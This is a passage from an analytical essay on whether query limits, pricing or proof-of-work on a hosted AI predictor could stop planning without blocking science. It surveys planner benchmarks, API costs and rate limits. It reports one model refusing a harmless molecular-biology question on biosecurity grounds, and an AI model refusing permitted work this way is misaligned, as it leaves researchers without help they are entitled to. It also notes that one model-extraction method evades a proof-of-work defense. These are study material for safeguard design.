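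Ganapavarapu and Patel report that the stronger baseline made almost 30 real tool calls per task, while the simulating agents made between one and eight. They propose an additional measure that rewards fewer, more reliable calls, and with it included, five of the six simulating agents beat the baseline. That measure is reasonable if real calls are expensive or risky, but an operator who mainly cares about finishing the task would still choose the baseline.

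The study doesn't count simulated calls, but token use gives an idea of the cost. With gpt-oss-120b as the planner, the baseline used about 50,000 tokens per task and the simulating agents used between 83,000 and 302,000. The study also can't separate the effect of bad predictions from that of missing feedback because, to save money, the simulating agents carried out their plans without revising them when something went wrong. The officer's loop replans after every leg, so it would not have this handicap.

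A weak predictor can also make planning worse than acting at random. In a small simulated environment, *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested a planner that searched two steps ahead using a language model's predictions. The planner scored 0.0, while random actions averaged 3.8 and a rule of thumb without any model scored 5.0. Some of the failure may come from replies that the program couldn't read, which it treated as predictions that nothing would happen. The search took about 86 seconds per episode.

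Success also depended on the quality of the predictor in *World Reasoning Arena* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). At each decision, a vision-language model (one that handles images as well as text) proposes actions, a world model simulates the outcome of each, and the vision-language model picks one. PAN, a world model from the team that built the benchmark, raised the number of successes by four in 15 household scenarios (26.7 percentage points) and by 11 in 47 tabletop tasks (23.4 points). Nvidia's Cosmos 1 led to one more success in the household scenarios and one fewer in the tabletop tasks, while Meta's V-JEPA 2 led to one fewer in the household scenarios and five more in the tabletop tasks.

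The published results don't include the number of simulations per decision. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) criticises the design for simulating at every decision point, even when the agent doesn't need to. A planner that skipped simulation for easy decisions would send fewer queries, but it would need some way to identify those decisions.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents decide how often to query. They tested nine vision-language models on navigation, puzzle and robot tasks. The agents could experiment in an exact copy of the environment, so predictor quality wasn't a factor. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the copy available. Some used it in fewer than 1% of cases, while others misread the results or failed to compare alternatives.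 Requiring agents to simulate before acting didn't reliably fix the problem.

I don't think this result is much evidence about a planning loop, where a script does the querying and comparing. The failures in Qian and colleagues' study came from leaving those steps to the agent's judgement.

Finally, some tasks are too easy for prediction to matter. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) trained a small network to predict the result of every available action at each step of a workflow. Their program passes a shortlist of the most valuable and the riskiest actions to a language model, which chooses one. This one-step lookahead uses one prediction per available action at each step.

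In their main experiment, success was 66.8% for an agent that replans as it goes and 83.8% with the predictions. However, that experiment used a statistical imitation of GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The real GPT-4o-mini completed every task on the same four benchmarks with or without the predictions. With them, its mistaken beliefs about the state of the workflow fell from 17.6% to 3.5%, and it used about 20% more tokens. In another comparison in the paper, also with live runs on one of the benchmarks, success was 75.5% without the predictions and 79.5% with them. On a separate test of following links through a database of facts, live success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, and token use rose by three quarters.

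### Collecting the predictions once

All the planners so far query their model for each new problem. Two recent experiments did most of their querying before planning, which could reduce the number of queries during planning to zero.

In the environment where language-model lookahead scored 0.0, *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* also tested a planner that searched three steps ahead through a synthesised program that imitated the environment. It scored 7.5, the same as a planner with access to the real environment, and its planning took 0.03 seconds. Once operators have a program like this, they can search a thousand plans without querying the hosted predictor.

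*Bellman Language Models* (2026) more directly tests a predictor that supplies probabilities. The test uses a simulated coding agent with 46 reachable states that must finish each task as quickly as possible. A language model read a one-page description and estimated, in one pass, how likely each move was to lead to each outcome. An ordinary program then used those estimates to compute the best move in every state. The resulting policy took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as a policy computed from the true probabilities.

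The language model planned worse when it chose the moves itself than when it made estimates and a simple program chose, which is the arrangement that suits a predictor. Choosing for itself, it took 32.96 minutes with quick judgements and 32.21 after reasoning about each one, and it agreed with the true-probability policy in only 54% and 59% of states respectively.

The experiment is small, and the write-up acknowledges some flaws. Claude models wrote the simulated world and also produced the estimates, so the probabilities may have been unusually easy for them to guess. The list of states was designed to contain everything the planner needed, and making such a list is much of the work in practice. The policy also wasn't the best possible, since a standard method that also tracks what the agent can't observe took 27.9 minutes.

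The agency would pay only once for the 55,296 queries that fill in the table for the officer's simplified world. It could then replan as often as it liked without querying the provider again, until conditions changed enough to make the table wrong. A limit on queries per decision would therefore do little against an operator who works this way.

### Searches with an exact checker

Programs that use language models to search for mathematical results make far more queries. *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which a language model writes short programs, a separate evaluator runs and scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as examples for the next attempt. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496.

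AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, works on whole files of code and uses stronger language models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Strassen's 1969 algorithm. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. According to the paper, FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. A better proposer cut the number of samples about a thousandfold, even though the problems were harder.

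These numbers are a poor guide to how many forecasts a planning loop should buy because they count queries to the proposer. The scoring happens on the operator's own computers and is exact, since a program either produces a valid set of 512 points or doesn't. If the evaluator is correct, no program can win by fooling it, however many are tried, so extra attempts can only help.

The officer has no such evaluator until day twelve. Because of the optimizer's curse, an operator who relies on forecasts gains less from a million queries than a mathematician does.

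Many scientific uses fall between the two. A chemist could ask a predictor which of a thousand compounds is most likely to bind to a protein, then test the top ten in a laboratory. The laboratory test would catch most of the overrated compounds, so the chemist can reasonably search further with the predictor than the officer should.

### Forecasting a world with other people in it

None of these planners uses a general-purpose forecaster. LaLa-World predicts robot scenes, Lookahead-R predicts software replies, and the game-playing systems predict games. The experiment closest to the officer's problem is *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can predict the results of an action when other people are also making decisions.

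Ni and colleagues used two sources of data. The first was records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and then reveal them together. The second was trades on Polymarket, a betting market where prices reflect the chance of real events. For each decision, they asked a model to predict what would happen next, once with everyone's actions and once with only the planner's own. The second question is harder because of what it leaves out:

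P(O | H, a) = Σ P(b | H, a) × P(O | H, a, b).

Here O is the outcome, H is the history so far, a is the planner's action, and the sum runs over b, the others' possible actions. The officer's queries have the same form. To estimate how likely the filters are to arrive if the agency picks port 2, a predictor has to predict what the port authority, the carriers and the other relief agencies will do, and what would result from those actions and the agency's choice.

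The models were much better at working out the result of known actions than at predicting what other people would do. After training on game records, an 8-billion-parameter model predicted the exact next Diplomacy board 65.1% of the time when it had every player's orders, and 20.8% when it had only one player's. With one player's orders, in the phases with the most interaction between players, it was right 1.8% of the time, about the same as assuming that everybody else does nothing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, without special training, fell from 40.5% with every player's orders to 7.5% with one player's. The drop was smaller on Polymarket, where the trained model predicted whether the price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Its accuracy there went from 65.5% to 60.2%, and in many of those cases the planner's own large order was moving the price.

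A planner may need much less than an exact prediction of the whole board, but results were similar on a more lenient measure that gives credit for each unit in the right place. The trained model scored 97.7% when given all the players' orders and 84.3% when given only one player's, while predicting an unchanged board scored 81.5%. Larger models and longer histories helped little.

The gap also affected decisions. When only their own action was known, the models overestimated how often their plans would succeed and were less useful for choosing between actions. Ni and colleagues did find that agents learned better policies by practising in games simulated by the models. This suggests that more queries to such a predictor would mostly make the officer more confident in plans that depend on what other people do.

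No published experiment seems to have measured how many queries a planning loop needs when its predictor is a general scientific forecaster such as the one Bengio and colleagues propose, but existing results allow a rough guess. If the officer scores 90 plans before each of the six decisions, as many as Opus 5 proposed in the largest LaLa-World search, and asks each question in three wordings to catch errors, the whole operation takes 1,620 queries. A weaker proposer would need more, while an operator who could build a table or a simulator first might need almost none during the operation. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and it doesn't cover the quality of the plans.

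The table compares the measured planners. Where a study has no version of its planner without the predictive model, the last column gives the nearest comparison.

| Planner | Task | Who proposes | Queries or simulations | Result | Without simulation, or nearest comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues | Chess, shogi, Go | Its own network | 800 simulations per move in training | Go rating of 5,185 (AlphaGo Zero) | 3,055 |
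| MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues | Atari games | Its own network | 50 simulations per move | 2,041% of human score | 1,921% (R2D2) |
| RAP, Hao and colleagues | Six-move block puzzles | The same language model | 20 simulations per puzzle | 42% | 0% |
| WebDreamer, Gu and colleagues | Website tasks | The same language model | A few simulated clicks per step | About 24% | About 18% |
| Lookahead-R, Wu and colleagues | Choosing software tools | Retrieval and an 8B language model | 30 rollouts per request | 77.4% of tasks | 75.8% (ToolGen) |
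| LaLa-World, Song and colleagues | Wall and PointMaze | Claude Opus 5 | 90 rollouts per attempt | 100.0% and 31.2% | 95.8% and 56.2% (optimiser, 9,000 rollouts) |
| MCP-Cosmos, Ganapavarapu and Patel | Multi-tool tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not reported | 36.0% to 52.1% | 56.6% |
| World Reasoning Arena, Gao and colleagues | 47 tabletop tasks | Vision-language model | Every decision, number not reported | 23.4 points higher with PAN, 2.1 lower with Cosmos 1 | Same planner alone |
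| Hybrid planner, Song and Cai | Workflow tasks, live runs | GPT-4o-mini | One per available action per step | 100% | 100% |
| *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* | Small simulated environment | Exhaustive search | Two-step lookahead, number not reported | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| *Bellman Language Models* | 46-state coding agent | Exhaustive calculation | One pass of estimates | 29.94 minutes | 32.21 minutes |
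| AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues | Mathematics and code | Language models | Thousands of proposals, exact scoring | Improved about 20% of more than 50 problems | Millions of proposals (FunSearch) |

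## Do price, rate limits and latency make the search impractical?

Price, rate limits and latency don't make a search impractical at the size recent planners use. The rough guess of 1,620 queries for the whole relief operation comes to about $650 at a fairly high price per answer, and the officer could have the answers for each decision within a few minutes. Price does rule out the largest searches, since the sampling tree with 4.1 billion branches would cost more than a billion dollars. Whether searches between these sizes are practical depends on how the provider sells its answers.

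### What one prediction costs

The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose exists only as a design, so it has no price. The nearest measurements come from language models that predict how software will respond to an action. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models predict what a terminal, a coding workspace, an Android phone or a website would show next, and recorded the latency and the cost at list prices. A prediction cost $0.04 to $0.39 and took 11 to 46 seconds with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost $0.01 to $0.68 and took 14 to 49 seconds with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The DeepSeek model was cheaper on terminal tasks but more expensive on the other three, so the cheaper model for one kind of question may not be the cheaper one for another.

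Better predictions also cost more. On the terminal tasks, a single call to Sol cost about 4 cents and scored 55.8 out of 100 for how closely it matched the real output. Long and colleagues' method lets the model look up notes compiled from past sessions and track what has changed. It made five calls per prediction, cost about 19 cents and scored 64.9. A version with a fixed lookup and fewer calls kept about 80% of the improvement for 29% of the cost.

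A second experiment suggests the fuller method is worth paying for, even if nine points seems a small gain. An AI agent played a household text game inside the simulated world, and the researchers replayed its actions in the real game. With single-call predictions, the agent succeeded in 97% of simulated games but only 3% of replays. With the fuller method, it succeeded in 88% of simulated games and 85% of replays. The methods differed less in a science-laboratory game, where 45% of replays succeeded with single-call predictions and 60% with the fuller method.

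An officer who buys the cheapest predictions may therefore end up with one of the "false treasures" described earlier. But Long and colleagues measured costs and replays on different tasks, so their figures don't give the price of a plan that works.

### The bill for each search

The table uses an illustrative price of $0.40 and waiting time of 30 seconds per answer. The price is close to the most expensive result for Sol. The last column is for an operator who can send 100 queries at once.

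| Search | Queries | Cost | One at a time | 100 at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortlist from a good proposer | 59 | $24 | 30 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Two-step search | 360 | $144 | 3 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| Rough guess for the whole operation | 1,620 | $648 | 13.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| Table for the simplified world | 55,296 | $22,118 | 19 days | 4.6 hours |
| Every complete plan | 262,144 | $104,858 | 91 days | 22 hours |
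| Sampling tree, five samples per action | 4.1 billion | $1.6 billion | 3,900 years | 39 years |

The filters have to arrive within twelve days, and an officer who sent one query at a time could neither fill in the table nor score every plan by then. Sending 100 queries at once would leave ample time for both, but cost would then be the obstacle.

At 40 cents per query, the 4,428 simulator queries needed to estimate one plan's chance of success would cost $1,771, while a predictor that returns the probability directly would need only one query at the same price.

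The officer also has to pay for the proposer, but this costs little. If a language model writes 59 plans of 500 tokens each at $50 per million tokens, they cost about $1.50.

### Why the price of an answer can move

The Scientist AI design includes two features that could make an answer more expensive. Bengio and colleagues let the Predictor either return the network's direct estimate or work through explanations. In the second mode, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as "the dock workers are on strike" or "customs has waived inspections for relief goods". The system then averages over a small set of them. In simplified form, with K sampled explanations z₁ to z_K,

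Q(G | x) ≈ (1/K) × Σ Q(G | x, zₖ).

With K = 8, one answer takes eight evaluations of the network, plus the work of writing the explanations. The guardrail also predicts harm twice, with and without the answer. If each of those predictions also averages over eight explanations, the total is 24 evaluations per answer. The prediction without the answer might be the same for all eight warehouses. If so, the provider could compute it once, reducing the total to about 16 per answer.

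However, an evaluation may be cheap. For a direct estimate, the network reads the question once and returns a number, whereas a language model often writes hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. Nobody knows yet whether a hosted Predictor would cost more or less per answer than Sol.

Providers also offer discounts that suit planning loops especially well. The officer's queries all begin with the same description of the flood, the stock and the ports, and only the plan at the end changes. With prompt caching, a provider stores the shared part and charges much less when a later query reuses it. On Anthropic's rate card, Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with limited availability, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Reading stored input costs $0.25 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. Batch processing, in which the provider answers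 a large set of queries later instead of immediately, halves every price, and Anthropic says the two discounts combine.

The table assumes that each query uses the same 20,000 tokens of background, adds 200 tokens describing the plan, and gets a 1,000-token answer. It also assumes that every query after the first reuses the stored background, and it leaves out the small charge for storing it.

| Terms | Per query | 59 queries | 262,144 queries |
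| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full price | $0.252 | $14.87 | $66,060 |
| Shared background cached | $0.057 | $3.36 | $14,942 |
| Cached and batched | $0.0285 | $1.68 | $7,471 |
| Cached and batched, answer of 10 tokens | $0.00375 | $0.22 | $983 |

The lowest price in the table is about one-hundredth of the illustrative $0.40. At that price, the officer would get a probability with no reasoning behind it, and the replay experiment gives some reason to distrust quick predictions. An officer could still use them to discard obviously bad plans, then pay for careful answers about the few hundred that remain. A predictor built to return probabilities would normally give short answers like these.

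### What published limits allow

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the standard allowances for customers who use Claude through its API. Anthropic sorts customers into tiers by usage history and account standing. Each tier has a monthly spending cap and per-minute caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens. The table below shows the three standard tiers' allowances as of November 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 combined, the models with the tightest token limits. It uses the 1,000-token answer and the cached price of 5.7 cents, borrowed from Mythos 5.1.

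| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Queries within the cap | Output tokens per minute | Queries per minute | Time for 262,144 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $500 | About 8,800 | 100,000 | 100 | 44 hours |
| Build | $1,000 | About 17,500 | 300,000 | 300 | 15 hours |
| Scale | $200,000 | About 3.5 million | 800,000 | 800 | 5.5 hours |

An operator on the Start tier who queried continuously would reach the monthly spending cap in about an hour and a half, so the cap is a much tighter constraint than the rate limit. At this price, querying the complete list of plans would exceed the monthly caps on the Start and Build tiers, but the 1,620-query operation costs $92, well under the smallest cap. At 40 cents per query, that operation costs $648, which is over the Start cap but under the Build cap. Once a customer reaches the cap, service stops until the first day of the next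 month unless Anthropic raises the limit. A stoppage could seriously delay a relief agency in the middle of a flood.

Caching affects speed as well as price, because Anthropic doesn't count input read from the cache towards its limit on input tokens. Without caching, the officer's 20,200-token queries would reach the Start tier's input limit for Fable (500,000 tokens per minute) at about 25 queries per minute. With caching, they would reach the output limit first, at 100 queries per minute.

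Batch requests have separate limits. An organisation on the Build tier can have 300,000 of them waiting at once, enough for all 262,144 plans. At the cheapest price in the previous table, the whole search costs $983, just under the tier's $1,000 monthly cap. The officer might therefore be able to score every plan on an ordinary account, at least with quick answers.

The sampling tree is impractical even for large customers. Its 4.1 billion queries would cost about $233 million at 5.7 cents each and take 97 years under the Scale tier's spending cap.

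Anthropic says these limits are meant to mitigate misuse and manage capacity, and it tries to minimise their effect on common usage. New organisations may start on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which could delay an operator. Customers on the Custom tier have no monthly cap and negotiate their limits with Anthropic. AWS also sells access to Claude under the same schedule, and Anthropic manages the limits there. Other providers set their own terms, and one that wanted to restrict planning could set far lower limits than Anthropic has set for its general-purpose language model.

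### Which searches have to wait

A rate limit affects the total number of queries, while latency affects the number that must happen in sequence. Let N be the number of queries, P the number the operator can send at once, L the waiting time for one answer, and D the length of the longest chain in which each query depends on the previous answer. If every query takes about the same time, a well-organised search takes at least

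max(N/P, D) × L

and at most about (N/P + D) × L.

Scoring a shortlist of 59 plans has D = 1 because no question depends on the answer to another. The officer can send all the questions together and wait 30 seconds. A search like the largest one in LaLa-World, with three rounds of 30 plans, has D = 3 and takes 90 seconds plus the proposer's writing time. Asking each question in three wordings triples the queries in each round but doesn't add a round. A six-step rollout has D = 6 and takes three minutes, and 90 rollouts run side by side can finish in about the same time.

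Monte Carlo tree search is much harder to speed up because each simulation uses earlier results to decide which branch to explore. At 30 seconds each, AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move would take 6.7 hours if run one at a time, and six decisions would take 40 hours. Programmers can run some simulations at the same time, but some queries may then go to branches that earlier results would have ruled out. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because its network ran close to the search program and returned results very quickly.

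If a provider deliberately slowed each answer by a minute, the shortlist would take one minute longer and the sequential tree search more than 13 hours longer. An operator facing such delays would switch to a method with fewer sequential steps, though the proposer would then get less feedback.

Whether price, rate limits and latency matter depends on the goal. The relief agency makes six decisions over twelve days, so it can easily wait half an hour for each. A chemist choosing compounds for next week's tests could wait overnight and use the batch discount. A trader using the hourly price forecasts that Ni and colleagues tested could run 90 queries at once, but would have trouble running them in sequence, which takes 45 minutes. A robot arm that corrects its grip several times a second can't wait 30 seconds for an answer, and a customer using a software assistant might give up after one or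 two such waits.

Operators with fast-moving problems can sometimes query the predictor beforehand and store the probabilities in a table, as in *Bellman Language Models*. The provider's latency then affects only how often they can refresh the table. Anthropic also offers a fast mode for some of its models, with its own rate limits, so some customers can wait less without changing their method.

### How quickly prices are falling

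Whether the larger searches stay expensive depends on the trend in AI prices, which researchers disagree about. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the price per token at equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In September 2026 it said that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold each year.

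A token price can mislead an operator because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, a standard test. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year among models that offered the best score for their price. For models in general, the fall was almost half as large. On a set of difficult science questions, the cost fell 31-fold per year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

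Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models, which were larger and reasoned for longer, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. So an operator who always wants the best available predictor may pay more for each answer, even though last year's quality now costs much less.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall. Zhu estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks and then fitted

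log p = α + β × θ + δₜ,

where p is the list price per token, θ is the model's capability, and the month effect δₜ shows how the price changes at constant capability. The index fell about 40% per year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Two months in which new models arrived produced half of that fall, and the index showed no decline from January to July 2026. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks define capability. Without six that Zhu flagged as possibly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, the central estimate drops to about 29%.

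An earlier version of the paper also reported a result for the price per completed task, the measure closest to what a planner pays, but the November 2026 version withdraws it. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, taken in July or August 2026, and had applied it to every earlier month. The available data don't show whether the price per task rose or fell.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. As Zhu explains, Epoch AI's thirteenfold figure tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's index tracks list prices across all models on sale. A planner who knows what quality of forecast is good enough would choose the cheapest model that provides it, so the Epoch AI and Gundlach figures are more relevant, as long as benchmark scores are a fair guide to forecasting ability.

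Even if prices fall at the fastest estimated rate, deep searches will become affordable only gradually. The table shows how long prices would have to keep falling to offset the eightfold increase in cost from adding one decision, and to bring the cost of the 4.1-billion-query tree down to what the complete list of 262,144 plans costs now.

| Estimate | Fall per year | One more decision | Sampling tree at today's price of the complete list |
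| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | 13-fold | 10 months | 3.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper end | 10-fold | 11 months | 4.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower end | 5-fold | 15 months | 6 years |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 4.1 years | 19 years |

A proposer that cuts the search from 262,144 plans to 59 saves as much as three years of price falls at Epoch AI's rate, and the officer gets that saving immediately. The choice of model also affects the price more than a year or two of those falls. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found input prices ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, although the cheapest and most expensive models are not substitutes.

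Prices may also start to fall more slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If that continues, providers would have less reason to cut prices and more reason to ration queries, and planning loops would have to compete with other uses for the same computers.

### Who can afford to search

A simple way to judge the price is to divide the extra cost of a search by the extra chance of success, which gives the amount success must be worth for the search to pay for itself. In the earlier example with bell-shaped errors, the chance of success rose from 60% without a search to 68% with 59 plans and 76% with all 262,144.

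At 40 cents per query, scoring the shortlist costs $23.60 and raises the chance of delivering the filters on time by eight percentage points, so it pays if on-time delivery is worth more than about $300 to the agency. Scoring all the plans adds another eight points for about $105,000, which pays only if on-time delivery is worth more than $1.3 million. Caching and batching lower that $1.3 million threshold to about $93,000.

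A small charity or a private person can therefore afford the search that brings the first half of the benefit. Even at 40 cents per query, a $500 monthly cap covers 1,250 queries, enough for about 20 shortlists. The search would be too expensive only for trivial goals, such as choosing a restaurant, and at the cached price of $3.36 per shortlist it might be worth the price for most of those too.

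Larger organisations can pay for many more queries. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. That would buy 7,500 queries at 40 cents each. A company with a shipment worth tens of millions of dollars could pay full price to score the complete list of plans. But if a few of those plans are badly overrated, as in the earlier example with one bad score in a thousand, the company would pay $105,000 for a worse plan than the $24 shortlist usually provides.

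## Could a query budget stop planning but leave science usable?

A provider that wanted to stop planning could set a cap far below the commercial limits. A cap that only counted queries would hurt research more than planning, because a planner with a good proposer makes fewer queries than many scientists do. Capping estimated harm or vetting users avoids this problem, but nobody has worked out how to run a harm budget, and vetting relies on users keeping their promises after approval.

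### What scientists would ask

Some of the best public figures on scientific use come from genomics. AlphaGenome predicts how a stretch of DNA affects, for example, the activity of nearby genes. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* describes a free hosted service that suits studies needing thousands of predictions, but probably not those needing more than a million. Blockchain News' *AlphaGenome API by Google DeepMind Achieves 1 Million Daily Calls* reports a company figure from January 2026 of more than a million calls a day from more than 3,000 users.

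That averages about 330 calls per user per day. The officer's operation averages 135 per day, or 1,620 queries over twelve days. A few heavy users may account for most of AlphaGenome's traffic, so a typical user could send far fewer than 330.

Geneticists also use services that look up known facts about DNA variants. GeneBe's *Limits ant troubleshooting* lists a daily allowance of tens of thousands of requests for account holders. One person's genome differs from the reference genome at four to five million positions, so a day's allowance covers only a preselected subset of that person's variants.

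For other kinds of research, the method determines the number of queries:

- In a parameter sweep, a researcher varies several inputs and records the result of every combination. A hydrologist who wants the chance of a levee failing for ten rainfall totals, ten river levels, ten dam releases and ten soil conditions needs 10⁴ = 10,000 answers.
- A sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a result. A standard method needs N × (k + 2) model runs for k inputs and N random starting samples. With ten inputs and 1,000 samples, that is 12,000.
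- In virtual screening, a chemist scores a library of compounds to decide which to test. This takes one query per compound, and libraries range from thousands of compounds to many millions.
- Bayesian optimisation chooses experiments one after another, using a statistical model of the results so far. A biochemist who runs 20 experiments and has the predictor score 50 candidate mixtures before each one sends 1,000 queries.

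| Use | Queries |
| --- | --- |
| Guided planner, one shortlist | 59 |
| Bayesian optimisation, 20 experiments | 1,000 |
| Guided planner, whole relief operation | 1,620 |
| Parameter sweep, four inputs | 10,000 |
| Sensitivity analysis, ten inputs | 12,000 |
| Planner that fills in a table for the simplified world | 55,296 |
| Planner that scores every complete plan | 262,144 |
| Virtual screening | Thousands to millions |

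The biochemist's program proposes mixtures, queries the predictor for how likely each is to give a good yield, runs the best one and adds the result to the next round of queries. This is a planning loop that controls laboratory experiments instead of a truck. Virtual screening is also planning, with one-step lookahead over compounds. Because some ordinary research is planning, a provider can't block planning without blocking that research too.

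### Where a cap would have to sit

Most of the benefit of a guided search comes from the first few queries. In the earlier example with bell-shaped errors, the 59-plan shortlist raised the chance of success from 60% to 68%. By the same calculation, the best of ten plans has a 65% chance and the best of two has 62%. A cap of ten queries for the whole operation leaves two thirds of the shortlist's benefit. The provider would have to allow only two queries to remove three quarters of that benefit.

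A cap of ten queries rules out sweeps, screens and sensitivity analyses. It still allows some research, such as a doctor asking how likely one trial is to succeed. A Bayesian optimisation with only five candidates to check before each of 20 experiments takes 100 queries, but a cap high enough to allow that also allows the officer's shortlist. So the claim that any cap low enough to stop a guided planner also stops ordinary research is nearly right, except for researchers who need only a few answers.

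A cap works better against planners who lack a good way to propose plans. A monthly limit of 20,000 queries would allow the sensitivity analysis but rule out both the table for the simplified world and the full list of plans. An operator might need a search as large as those two for an unfamiliar problem, where neither a person nor a language model can suggest sensible plans. The limit would make such operators wait, pay for an exemption or give up, but it would also stop large scientific screens.

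Query limits designed for casual use already get in researchers' way. The public interface of gnomAD, a database of how common genetic variants are, is built for people browsing one variant, gene or region at a time. In the user-forum thread *Blocked when using API to get AF*, someone replied that the service doesn't support batch queries for a miscellaneous list of variants and offered a script that fetches a list slowly enough to stay within the limits. In *Feedback from using the GraphQL API for ClinPGx*, another user listed those limits among the problems they met while collecting data for a few thousand records.

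AlphaGenome's heaviest users can avoid the hosted service's limits by downloading the model's weights, which are available on Hugging Face for non-commercial use. A provider that keeps its weights private to prevent unsupervised planning can't offer scientists this option.

### Limits by goal, topic or price

The provider could cap the number of queries per goal instead of the total number. All of the officer's queries end in "arrive by day twelve", so a cap of 50 per goal would limit the officer but not a geneticist who asks one question about each of 10,000 variants. This separates optimising one outcome from mapping many, which is closer to what the provider cares about. It would still block the chemist, whose million queries all concern one protein, and the hydrologist, whose 10,000 all concern one levee. The provider would also have to decide when two differently worded questions have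 the same goal.

Limiting queries by topic is simpler, and providers already do this for hazardous biology. According to Forkast, a trade publication, Claude Fable 5's safeguards diverted about 85% fewer harmless biology queries after Anthropic updated the system in August 2026. The system still sends questions about virology, toxicology, molecular design and drug design to a less capable model. Virtual screening falls within those topics.

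bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives an example of what such limits cost researchers. The blog's author and a colleague asked several models about a laboratory technique that removes human cells' DNA from patient samples so that scientists can study the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, and the four open-weight models all answered, and the colleague, a molecular biologist, gave the best open-weight answers 85%, against 75% for Opus 5. This is one question with one grader, but the author reports similar refusals of basic questions about DNA.

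Topic limits make sense when the topic itself makes an answer dangerous. They do little to limit planning in general, because someone planning to deliver filters would ask the same questions about ports and trucks as someone planning to corner the local market in them.

The provider could also charge more for each successive answer. If the nth answer costs $0.40 × (1 + n/1,000), the officer's operation costs about $1,170 instead of $648, or 1.8 times as much. The sensitivity analysis costs about $33,600 instead of $4,800, or seven times as much. This pricing raises costs most for whoever needs the most answers, which in this case is the scientist.

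A steeper price doesn't fix this. If the price doubled every ten queries, the 59-query shortlist would cost about $330, which would still be worth paying if the agency valued on-time delivery at more than about $4,100. A 300-query study would cost about $6 billion.

### Charging in computation

Proof of work makes users spend computing time, rather than money, before they can read an answer. To make model extraction harder, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) designed a version that adjusts the amount of work to each user's behaviour (*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*).

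The work is a puzzle called HashCash. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer looks for an ending that makes a scrambling function turn the extended string into a result starting with k zero bits. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero bit doubles the expected work. The server can check a solution with one calculation.

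To set k, the provider estimates how much each query reveals. It trains a group of models on its own data and has them vote on the answer. The more they disagree, the more the answer reveals. The provider adds up these estimates for each user and compares the total with the one expected from an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The required solving time grows exponentially with the difference between the two totals. The provider needs to store only one number per user.

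Dziedzic and colleagues tested the scheme on image classifiers. The table gives their results for a classifier of handwritten digits, including the total time to send the queries and solve the puzzles. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the answers.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary user, random digit images | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
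| Extractor using unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Extractor using synthetic images | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% |
| Extractor using digit images (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

The ordinary user waits 14% longer, well inside the paper's target of at most twice the original time. The extractor using unrelated photographs waits almost 290 times longer. MixMatch, which combines a small number of answers with extra unlabelled images, makes the most accurate copy. Its queries are ordinary digit images, so an extractor using it waits no longer than an ordinary user. It has the same advantage on the two harder datasets in the paper. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that the method needs relevant images, which an extractor may not be able to collect.

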